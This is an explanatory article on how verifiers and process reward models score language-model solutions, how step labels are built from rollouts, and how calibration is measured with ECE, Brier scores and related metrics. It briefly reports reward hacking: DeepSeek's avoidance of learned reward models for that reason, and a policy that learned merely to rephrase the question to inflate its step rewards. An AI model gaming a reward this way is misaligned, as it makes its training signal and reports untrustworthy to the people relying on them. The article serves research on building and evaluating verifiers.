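# Calibrating verifiers and process reward models: overconfidence and disagreement with ground truth

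## Verifiers, process reward models and ground-truth returns

A verifier is a program or model that scores a language model's output, either by marking it right or wrong or by giving a probability that it is right. A process reward model (PRM) is a learned verifier that scores each step of a solution, not only its final answer. Developers use the scores to pick one answer out of many, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In both uses, the score substitutes for a fact that would take more work to establish, such as whether a proof is valid or a program works.

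### A problem, a prefix and a rollout

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level arithmetic problems. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 16 people share them equally, and the solver must find how many each person eats. A solution takes three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each.

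The policy is the language model that writes such solutions. A prefix is the problem plus the steps written so far, such as the question about Beth and the line "she bakes 8 dozen cookies". The same prefix can continue in different ways because a language model draws each word at random from a probability distribution. One continuation might reach 96 cookies and a final answer of 6, and another, with a dozen wrongly counted as ten, might reach 80 cookies and a final answer of 5. Each sampled completion is called a rollout.

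*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines the success probability of a prefix as the chance that a given policy, continuing from it, reaches a correct final answer. This probability depends on the policy as well as the text. A policy that often mistakes a dozen for ten has a lower success probability after the line about 8 dozen cookies than a policy that rarely does, even though the line is true.

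### What a verifier compares an answer with

The simplest verifiers are answer checkers. They extract the final answer, convert it to a standard form and compare it with an answer key, using string rules, numeric tolerance or symbolic algebra. For Beth's cookies, the checker tests whether the final answer is 6 and does not check the steps that led to it. If the output is a program, the verifier can run it on unit tests, which pair inputs with the outputs that a correct program must give. Proof checkers such as Lean verify mathematical proofs written in a formal language.

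Model judges are language models that read a response and return a verdict. Some compare the response with a reference answer, and others with a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubric-based training, in which a judge assesses each criterion and a formula combines the assessments into one reward. Rubrics allow reinforcement learning on tasks that have no single right answer, but the reward then depends heavily on the judge.

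An outcome reward model (ORM) reads a whole solution and outputs a score for its correctness. It scores without access to the correct answer, relying only on what it learned from past solutions labelled by whether their final answers were right. Process reward models (PRMs) also score without an answer key, but they score each step. According to *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), developers train some PRMs to judge whether a step contains an error, and others to estimate whether the policy can still complete the prefix correctly. Both kinds output a number between 0 and 1 for each step, so a user cannot tell from the output alone which kind is in use.

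Any of these verifiers can err in two directions. A false negative is a correct output that the verifier rejects, as when the key holds 0.5, the policy writes 1/2 and the checker only matches strings. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, write $r^*$ for the reward that the designer intends and $\tilde r$ for the reward that the verifier gives. The two error rates are then

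$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1),$$

the share of wrong outputs that pass and the share of correct outputs that fail.

Whether a verifier has made an error depends on what the designer chooses as $r^*$. Suppose the policy reaches the correct answer through invalid reasoning, writing that four plus two is six, so each person eats 6 cookies. An answer checker accepts this. That is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if the designer only wants correct final answers.

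The ground-truth return is the reward an output should receive according to the best available check other than the verifier under test. In reinforcement learning, "return" means the total reward for one attempt, and a written solution usually receives a single reward at its end. The best available check depends on what is being tested. Researchers use an answer key to test a PRM on school arithmetic, but to test the program that applies the key, someone has to read the answers it rejected. The same program can therefore provide the ground truth in one experiment and be the verifier under test in another.

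### How scores select answers

Best-of-N is the most common use of a verifier outside training. The policy generates N complete solutions to a problem, the verifier scores each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

Using a PRM also requires a rule for combining the step scores into one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) multiplies them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each score is the probability that its step is correct given that the earlier ones are. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) takes the lowest score. Three steps scored 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 get a combined score of 0.68 if multiplied and 0.8 if the lowest is used. Multiplication lowers a long solution's score more than a short one's, even when the steps are equally good.

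Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, use a voting variant that adds up the scores of all samples with the same final answer and chooses the answer with the largest total. In their tests, this did slightly better than choosing the single top-scoring sample. It works only where a program can check whether two final answers are the same.

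Beam search uses PRM scores before any solution is complete. It keeps K partial solutions, and in each round the policy extends each of them by one step in M different ways. The PRM scores all K × M results, and the K best survive to the next round. With K and M both at 4, each round scores 16 prefixes and discards 12. If a good prefix is discarded because of a poor score, the search cannot recover it later.

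### How scores train a policy

In reinforcement learning the score changes the policy itself. The method that matters most here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO takes the expectation from a group of samples instead. For each question the policy writes G solutions, and the verifier gives each of them a reward. If $m$ is the mean of these rewards and $s$ their standard deviation, a solution with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

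$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}.$$

The update then makes the words in solutions with positive advantage more probable and those in solutions with negative advantage less probable. Clipping limits how much changing the policy can raise the objective in any one update, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model.

Suppose only the first of four solutions to Beth's problem is correct. An accurate verifier gives rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43, so the correct solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one wrong solution, the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages +1, +1, −1, −1. The false positive now has the same advantage as the correct solution, whose advantage has fallen by over 40%. If the verifier accepts all four, every reward equals the mean and the policy gets no training signal from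 the group.

The level of the scores drops out of this calculation. Adding 0.2 to every score in a group leaves every advantage where it was.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for PRMs. It normalises the step scores across the group. Each token then receives the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps, so early steps get credit for what follows them.

### From answer labels to step labels

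Trained verifiers for mathematical reasoning came to prominence with GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a model to solve the problems and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right and trained a second model to predict the label. At test time the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one, a gain about equal to that from a 30-fold increase in model size. The labels were known to be flawed because they marked a solution correct even if it reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

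To address that flaw, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind asked people to mark the first major mistake in each solution, which produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. The step labels made little difference to final answers: picking among samples with a process reward model (PRM) gave 14.1% errors, against 14.8% with an outcome reward model (ORM). The differences in reasoning were larger. A policy trained directly on final-answer correctness, without human worked solutions to imitate, made a mistake in 12.4% of the solutions whose final answer was right. Training against an ORM cut this to 5.5%, and the best policy trained with a PRM had a rate of 3.8%. These reasoning error rates are rough because they rest on 200 solutions per policy and depend on how the raters' judgments are combined. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to see the mistake, and 22.8% if one was enough.

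In the same study, Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that their ORM's predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. They warned that this might be specific to GSM8K, where a wrong method seldom produces the right answer.

Lightman and colleagues, again at OpenAI, used far more labels and harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 human judgements of steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Using the resulting PRM to choose among many sampled solutions solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. The PRM beat an ORM and a majority vote at every number of samples, and its lead widened as that number grew. On fresh science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, the PRM selected a correct answer for 72.9% of questions, the ORM for 63.8% and the majority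 vote for 61.3%.

The two large reward models were trained on different data, which confounded the comparison between them. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison in which only the form of the labels differed, using their large PRM instead of human labellers. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. They attribute the weaker result at DeepMind to scale, since a few step labels do about as well as many answer labels, and the advantage of step labels appears when there are many of both. That seems a fair reading of the two studies.

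Human step labels are expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* used none. Wang and colleagues had a model finish each partial solution several times and labelled the step by whether the completions reached the right answer. This gave them about 440,000 labelled solutions. Reinforcement learning on the step scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. When the PRM was used to choose among 256 samples on MATH, it beat a majority vote by 1.6 to 5.1 points, depending on the policy. The labels recorded whether a step could still lead to the right answer, whereas human labellers had judged whether the step was correct.

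*LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from the Lean proof checker to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language.

### Where verifiers are used in 2026

DeepSeek's models illustrate how practice has changed. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning, with answer matching for mathematics and test cases for code, and sampled 16 responses per question in GRPO. It did not use learned reward models, either ORMs or PRMs, for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a proof-writing system released later that year, DeepSeek trained a model verifier to look for flaws in the whole argument and trained the proof writer against it, because a final answer is weak evidence that a proof is valid.

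*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it uses a generative reward model, which reasons in text before scoring answers against rubrics. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and the developers train its judging and answering together.

PRMs have spread as well. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) lists PRMs for agents that navigate websites and write software, and adds one for data analysis. These tasks often have no answer key, so developers have to rely more on the learned score. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the scores of learned reward models and model judges as proxies for the intended objective, however widely developers use them.

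Suppose a PRM that estimates success gives Beth's prefix, the line about 8 dozen cookies, a score of 0.9. If that estimate is accurate, about ninety of every hundred rollouts from the prefix should end at the correct answer, 6. Beam search uses the score only to rank the prefix against its rivals. Other decisions depend on the value itself, and Park and colleagues name several: how many more samples to draw, when to backtrack, and when to answer "I don't know". They also found that even state-of-the-art PRMs often overestimate the chance of success, especially for weak policies and on hard problems unlike those in training.

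## What a step score is a probability of

A score of 0.9 on a solution step can mean that the step is probably valid, that the policy will probably finish correctly from there, or that writing the step made a correct finish more likely. A PRM can estimate one of these quantities accurately and another badly, so we can judge whether a score is overconfident only after deciding which quantity it should match.

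### Validity, success and progress

Human step labels mostly record validity. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, such as a technically valid but poor suggestion. Under the rubric of *VersaPRM* (2025), even a step in the wrong direction can count as good if it is accurate and logical to try. A step's validity does not depend on who continues the solution. Except on ambiguous steps, a perfect judge of validity would output only 0 or 1, so a score in between would reflect only the judge's uncertainty.

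A success probability usually lies between 0 and 1, because the outcome is still open. We write $q^{\pi}(c_t)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ succeeds from $c_t$, the prefix that ends with step $t$. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang et al.) uses this meaning for its step scores.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for a third quantity, the change in success probability across a step:

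$$A^{\pi}(c_t) = q^{\pi}(c_t) - q^{\pi}(c_{t-1}).$$

This formula is a step-level advantage. It compares a prefix with the prefix before it, whereas GRPO compares a whole solution with its group. It runs from −1 to 1, so it is not a probability. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, a beam search holds two prefixes. One step lowers the chance of success from the more promising prefix by 0.05, and another raises the chance from the weaker prefix by 0.20. A search that ranks by success probability alone keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one, so they add progress to the success estimate.

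Two cases show how the three quantities can differ. In the first, a strong policy writes "8 × 12 = 86 cookies", but in most rollouts it later checks the product, corrects it to 96 and answers 6. In the second, a weak policy correctly writes "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" and then nearly always counts a dozen as ten. The scores below use invented but plausible success rates.

| | Flawed step, strong policy | Valid step, weak policy |
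|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0 | 1 |
| Success probability before the step | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Success probability after the step | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Progress | −0.10 | 0 |

A score of 0.85 for the flawed step is exactly right as an estimate of the chance of success, but far too high as a probability that the arithmetic is correct. Progress is negative for the flawed step, as it should be, but the valid step gets no credit, and neither would a line that only restated the question.

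Both cases occur in real data. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) used small open models to run eight rollouts from each step of the solutions in ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first error. They treated the first step from which all eight rollouts failed as the predicted error. Predictions that came too early, on valid steps, clustered on questions the model seldom solved. For the stronger Qwen model, predictions that came too late clustered on questions it usually solved, where it could correct the error and continue.

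Some papers mix these meanings. *AutoPRM* (2024) had annotators look for the first step that was either incorrect or made the right solution unreachable unless revised, so its labels combine validity and success. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) classifies a step as correct from the change in score across it, which uses progress as a proxy for validity. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels a step by its estimated success relative to the preceding prefix, but uses an absolute threshold of 0.5 for the first step and wherever the preceding estimate is zero. Its positive labels therefore reflect relative success for some steps and absolute success for others.

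### Labels from rollouts

Developers can't observe a success probability directly, so they estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. They sample N rollouts from the prefix, compare each final answer with the answer key, and use K/N as the label, where K is the number of correct answers. If 12 of 16 rollouts from Beth's prefix end with the correct answer, 6, the label is 0.75.

Each rollout succeeds with the same chance $p$, independently of the others, so K follows a binomial distribution. Over many repetitions K/N averages exactly $p$, and its standard error is

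$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For a prefix with true value p = 0.5 and N = 16 rollouts, the standard error is 0.125. About one label in five would then be 0.31 or lower, or 0.69 or higher. With eight rollouts, a common choice, the standard error rises to 0.18. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts, and a ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step already needs 80 rollouts.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, prove that K/N has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator based on the same N results, so reducing the variance further without adding bias requires other information. They use rollouts from the next prefix, which needs its own rollouts anyway. The success probability of a prefix equals the average success probability after one more step by the same policy, so a weighted average of K/N and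 the estimate from the next step is still unbiased and can be less noisy.

Suppose a prefix has p = 0.5, and the policy's next step moves it to 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance. With eight rollouts, the prefix's own estimate has a variance of 0.031. The estimate from the next step has a variance of 0.11, because it also depends on which step the policy took. The best mix of the two has a variance of 0.024, about what ten rollouts would give. Sun and colleagues found a similar gain in simulation, and on 500 MATH problems their verifier beat the version without variance reduction by 2.2 points when choosing among 32 solutions. The method requires a guess at how widely next-step values spread, and it assumes a bell curve. It also requires the next step to come from the policy whose success it estimates.

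*ReST-RL* (2025) saves more computation by replacing full rollouts with a learned value model's score at the next step. Its proof of lower variance assumes that the learned model is unbiased, which is a strong assumption given how often Park and colleagues found PRMs overestimating success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* instead leaves the noise in the labels and trains on the counts K and N themselves. Setlur and colleagues found that a small sampling budget is better spread over many different prefixes, while a large one is better used for extra rollouts per prefix.

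### When one success is enough

Many PRMs train on a cruder label. The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise, and K/N is then called the soft label. All N rollouts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

$$\Pr(\text{hard label} = 1) = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

At p = 0.1 and N = 8, the label is positive with probability 1 − 0.43, or 57%, even though the policy fails nine times in ten from this prefix.

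| Success probability | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 94% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

Noise in soft labels partly averages out when a PRM trains on many similar prefixes, but the bias in hard labels does not. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the score equals the average label. With $N = 8$ rollouts, a PRM that minimized this loss on hard labels would therefore output 0.57 where the success probability $p$ is 0.1. The gap is widest near $p = 0.26$, where the score would be 0.91. Extra rollouts reduce the noise in a soft label, but they push the average hard label further from $p$.

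The same formula appears in Setlur and colleagues' work, where it instead gives the success rate of a system that samples several completions and uses a perfect verifier to pick a correct one. A PRM trained on hard labels could therefore be well calibrated for a policy with eight attempts and a perfect verifier, but heavily overconfident for the same policy with one attempt.

The hard label has some merit as evidence of validity because one successful completion is enough to mark a valid step as correct, however often a weak policy fails on the other attempts. Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with their own annotations of 160 GSM8K steps. The two agreed 86% of the time at N = 4 and less often as N grew, because more attempts gave bad steps more chances to reach the right answer by luck or by repairing the error. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human annotations as N grew. Verifiers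 trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well, and Wang and colleagues used hard labels because they fit an ordinary language-model training pipeline.

### The Qwen team's comparison

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the most thorough comparison of rollout labels with direct judgements of steps. The team labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once from rollouts and once by using a 72-billion-parameter language model to check each step. They trained a PRM on each set of labels and a third on the human labels of PRM800K, about 264,000 samples after removing overlap with the test set.

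They tested the PRMs in two ways. On ProcessBench, a PRM has to find the first error in a solution or report that there is none. Its score, F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. In the other test, the PRM picks one of eight solutions and is graded only on whether that solution's final answer is correct.

| Source of labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
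|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Rollout labels did worst at finding errors but best at picking right answers in Best-of-8, though the Best-of-8 differences are small and a plain majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all three. Zhang and colleagues attribute this reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps, which they found more often as problems got harder. A PRM that rejects such a solution loses a point in Best-of-8. On ProcessBench cases of this kind, a PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels caught 3.8% of the errors, while the same base model trained on PRM800K caught 38.2%.

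The PRM trained on the team's rollout labels also rejected valid steps. On olympiad problems, it reported an error in 59% of the fully correct solutions, against 3% for the PRM trained on the model judge's labels. This could be because rollouts from valid steps on hard problems often failed. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels accepted 94% of these solutions, though it found only 7% of the errors in the flawed ones.

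Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping only the solutions where rollouts and the model judge agreed on the location of the error. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. After this kind of filtering, hard labels clearly beat soft ones. Results got steadily worse as more successes were required for a positive label. Zhang and colleagues reason that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label of 0.6 on a valid step only blurs the distinction. That seems right for labels of validity, but 0.6 may be the correct value when the label is meant to be a probability of success, and rounding it up to 1 then introduces the bias shown in the table of hard labels.

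They also found that the best rule for combining step scores depends on the training labels. Multiplying the scores, or taking the lowest, worked better for PRMs trained on judgements, and using only the last score worked better for PRMs trained on rollouts. Each score from a rollout-trained PRM already estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct, and the last score takes every step into account, so multiplying three scores of 0.9 to get 0.73 does not give the chance of success.

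Neither test measured how well rollout labels estimate success, so the comparison does not show that they are bad estimates. ProcessBench measures validity, which favors labels that record validity. The human labels also cover different problems and solutions, and they contain errors.

### Success for which policy?

A developer who wants success probabilities still has to say whose. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a PRM's error into two parts. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that produced the training rollouts, $\pi_2$ the policy now in use, and $r(c)$ the PRM's score:

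$$r(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c) = \big[r(c) - q^{\pi_1}(c)\big] + \big[q^{\pi_1}(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c)\big].$$

The first bracket is the PRM's prediction error, which more data and better training can shrink. The second is the difference in ability between the two policies. If the labelling policy succeeds from a prefix 90% of the time and the current one 40%, the score from a PRM that learned its labels perfectly is still 0.5 too high for the current policy.

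No single score can be calibrated for every policy. Suppose two policies continue the same set of prefixes, and one finishes 80% of them correctly and the other 40%. The PRM's only input is the text, so its mean score on the set is the same for both policies, and the signed gap can be zero for at most one of them. When each policy writes its own prefixes, the quality of the steps may indicate how strong the policy is, but this helps a PRM only a little. Park and colleagues tested one PRM with six policies that solved between 23% and 80% of 500 MATH problems in a single try. The average distance between score and observed success, over groups of similar scores, was 0.28 for the weakest policy and 0.10 for the strongest. They also used the PRM to score questions before any step was written, when nothing in the text can distinguish the policies.

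Qiao and colleagues tested the two parts separately on problems with images. When the test labels came from the same source as the training labels and the problems were of a familiar kind, the PRM's errors centred on zero. When a weaker 2-billion-parameter model supplied the rollouts, the errors shifted upwards on both familiar and unfamiliar problems. The problem sets also differed between tests, so the change of policy may not be the only cause, but the shift is in the direction the formula predicts.

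Ding and colleagues try to remove the labelling policy's influence from the label. For steps shortly before the first failure, they divide the model's success rate from the prefix by its success rate on the whole question, and cap the result at 1. A weak model that solves a question 40% of the time and succeeds from the prefix 30% of the time gives 0.75. A strong model that solves it 90% of the time and succeeds from the prefix 70% of the time gives 0.78. The two labels nearly agree, which helps when several models supply the rollouts, but neither is a policy's probability of success. Each compares the chance of success after some steps with the chance at the start, so it is related to progress.

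A PRM can remain useful for a policy it is not calibrated for. *MASPRM* (2025) trained one on rollouts from a small Qwen model and used it unchanged to guide search with a Llama model. Accuracy was 8.7 to 13.0 points higher than when the search used the Llama model's own word probabilities. Setlur and colleagues recommend measuring progress under a different policy, which they call the prover. A prover that is too strong succeeds from any step, so the change in its chance of success after each step is close to zero. For their 27-billion-parameter policy, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the policy itself.

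### Value estimates or judgements of reasoning

Setlur and colleagues make the most direct case for value estimates. They argue that step rewards exist to produce correct answers, and that a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach one, so scoring those steps by validity could suppress useful exploration. Value estimates are also easy to check wherever there is an answer key, by running more rollouts and counting the correct answers. But they sometimes reward steps that make no progress. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's success probabilities as rewards, the policy learned to do nothing but rephrase the question, because a strong prover succeeds just as often after a rephrasing.

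Zhang and colleagues hold that a PRM should judge the current step, and that predicting future success should be left to a value model. Lightman and colleagues argue that, apart from accuracy, judging steps has the advantage of rewarding a policy for reasoning that people endorse and can interpret more easily. The case for judging steps is strongest for proofs, where the reasoning is what the reader wants, and for other tasks where someone will rely on the steps as well as the answer.

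Neither side has shown that the other estimates the wrong quantity, and the right choice depends on the use. Someone deciding how many more samples to draw needs the success probability of the policy that will draw them, while someone deciding whether to trust an argument needs the probability that it is valid. Problems arise when developers build a PRM for one purpose and interpret its scores for the other, and this affects some of the best-known evidence of overconfidence. The main PRM in Park and colleagues' tests is the 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues released, which was trained only on labels that a judge of step correctness had confirmed. If a weak policy writes a valid prefix but cannot finish the solution, a score near 1 is correct by Zhang and colleagues' standard, but Park and colleagues count it as an overestimate. Park and colleagues say that they read the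 scores as success probabilities, as anyone using them to set a sampling budget must. Still, part of the gap they measured comes from this difference in meaning and would appear even if the PRM judged every step perfectly.

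## Calibration and ranking, and how each is measured

A verifier is well calibrated if its scores match the actual probability that answers are correct, and it ranks well if it scores correct answers higher than wrong ones. It can do well at one and badly at the other, and none of the usual measures fully captures both.

Let $s$ be the score of an answer, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The verifier is calibrated if

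$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid s) = s$$

for every score it gives. For a PRM that estimates success, the condition is that prefixes scored 0.8 have an average success probability of 0.8. They need not each have a success probability of 0.8. Half of them could succeed every time and the other half 60% of the time.

### A worked example

Suppose a verifier scores 1,000 answers. It gives 600 of them a score of 0.9, and 480 of those (80%) are correct. It gives the other 400 a score of 0.3, and 120 of those (30%) are correct. The score of 0.3 matches the fraction of answers that are correct, while the score of 0.9 is 0.10 too high.

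The simplest measure is the signed gap, the mean score minus the mean ground-truth return:

$$\text{signed gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - y_i).$$

Here the mean score is 0.66 and the success rate is 0.60, so the signed gap is +0.06. The positive sign means the verifier is overconfident on average, but errors in opposite directions cancel. A verifier that scores half the answers 0.3 too high and the rest 0.3 too low has a signed gap of zero.

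Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids most of this cancelling. It sorts the answers into $B$ bins by score, takes the distance between mean score $\bar s_b$ and success rate $\bar y_b$ in each bin, and weights each distance by the number of answers $n_b$ in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar s_b - \bar y_b \rvert .$$

With one bin for each score, the example has an ECE of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. This equals the signed gap because neither bin is underconfident. In general, ECE is at least as large as the absolute value of the signed gap, and it does not show the direction of the error.

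Real verifiers give many different scores, so computing ECE requires choosing bins, and errors inside a bin still cancel. One of the three confidence measures compared in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) was a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's confidence in its own answers from the model's internal activations. On the same 842 questions, the probe had an ECE of 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen.

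Figures from different papers are even harder to compare. The distance of 0.28 that Park and colleagues measured for their weakest policy on MATH problems is an ECE. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.44 for the same PRM and policy. Binning can't fully explain the difference, because the Brier score, which uses no bins, also differs (0.24 versus 0.35). The two papers probably used different questions or prefixes.

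Average calibration error (ACE) gives every bin equal weight:

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \lvert \bar s_b - \bar y_b \rvert .$$

In the example, ACE is (0.10 + 0) / 2 = 0.05. ACE makes errors at rarely given scores more visible, but it counts a bin with three answers as much as one with three thousand. After Park and colleagues recalibrated their PRM, its ECE for the weakest policy on AIME, a hard American school competition, was 0.004 and its ACE was 0.13. That policy almost never solves an AIME problem, so presumably most prefixes fell into the lowest bin and a few in other bins produced the higher ACE. Other papers use ACE to mean adaptive calibration error, which puts the same number of answers in each bin.

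The Brier score is the mean squared distance between score and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - y_i)^2 .$$

A correct answer scored 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The whole example comes to 0.186. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. With $\bar y$ for the overall success rate,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar s_b - \bar y_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar y_b - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

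Reliability is the squared calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far each bin's success rate lies from the overall rate, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the policy is right. The example gives 0.006 − 0.060 + 0.240 = 0.186. The split is exact when all answers in a bin have the same score and approximate otherwise.

Ghosh and colleagues show why calibration and resolution are worth measuring separately. Models' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, about half the 0.070 from measuring agreement among ten sampled answers. But stated confidence also had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). It stayed close to the overall success rate of 28%, which kept its calibration error low but gave little information about whether any particular answer was correct.

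A drawback of the Brier score is that even perfect calibration does not bring it to zero. An answer that is correct with probability $p$ contributes at least $p(1-p)$ on average, whatever its score, so Brier scores from easy and hard benchmarks are not comparable. If a policy solves 2% of the problems, scoring every answer 0.02 gives a Brier score of about 0.02.

Park and colleagues also use a positive Brier score, which counts only overestimates:

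$$\text{positive Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(s_i - y_i,\, 0)^2 .$$

They compare scores with success rates estimated from rollouts, where the measure roughly matches its name. It is harder to interpret with right-or-wrong outcomes, because every wrong answer counts as an overestimate unless its score is 0. The 280 wrong answers scored 0.3 therefore add to the total even though that score is perfectly calibrated. The measure also does not penalize underconfidence, so a verifier that scores everything 0 gets a perfect result.

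The table compares four verifiers that score the same 1,000 answers, using all these measures and the AUC, a measure of ranking defined below. The calibrated verifier gives the first group 0.8 instead of 0.9. The squared verifier uses the squares of the calibrated scores, 0.64 and 0.09.

| | Example (0.9 and 0.3) | Constant (0.6) | Calibrated (0.8 and 0.3) | Squared (0.64 and 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
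| Signed gap | +0.06 | 0 | 0 | −0.18 |
| ECE | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| ACE | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Brier | 0.186 | 0.240 | 0.180 | 0.213 |
| Positive Brier | 0.122 | 0.144 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The constant verifier is perfectly calibrated and has a lower ECE than the example verifier, but it is useless for ranking because it gives every answer the same score. Squaring the scores keeps the answers in the same order but makes their calibration much worse.

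### Calibration within subgroups

A gap of 0.10 at the higher score may be less tolerable than it looks. Suppose 400 of the 600 answers scored 0.9 are to easy problems and 200 are to hard ones.

| Answers scored 0.9 | Number | Correct | Success rate | Score minus success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 400 | 380 | 95% | −0.05 |
| Hard problems | 200 | 100 | 50% | +0.40 |
| All | 600 | 480 | 80% | +0.10 |

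The verifier slightly underrates the easy answers and overrates the hard ones by 0.40. The measures above don't capture this difference because none of them uses the difficulty of the problem. Lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.8 would bring the ECE to zero, but the verifier would still overrate the hard answers by 0.30 and would now underrate the easy ones by 0.15.

Calibration within subgroups is the stricter condition that $\Pr(y = 1 \mid s, g) = s$ for every score $s$ and every group $g$. One tests it by computing the gap separately for each group. For a PRM, obvious ways to group the data are by problem difficulty and by policy, since Park and colleagues found the largest overestimates for weak policies and hard problems. Dividing the data too finely makes the estimates noisy. With 200 answers to hard problems, the standard error of the success rate is about 0.035, which is small beside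 a gap of 0.40, but with ten answers it would be 0.16.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained a model to state its own confidence, using a reward that included the Brier score. Its ECE fell during training, but it did not get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When they moved from one mathematics benchmark to a harder one, accuracy dropped by 39.1% and mean confidence by only 9.7%.

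Calibration is measured on a particular set of answers, and that set should match the use. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) therefore reports ECE and Brier scores both for all answers and for only those selected by best-of-N. The scores for selected answers are more relevant to a system that shows users only those answers.

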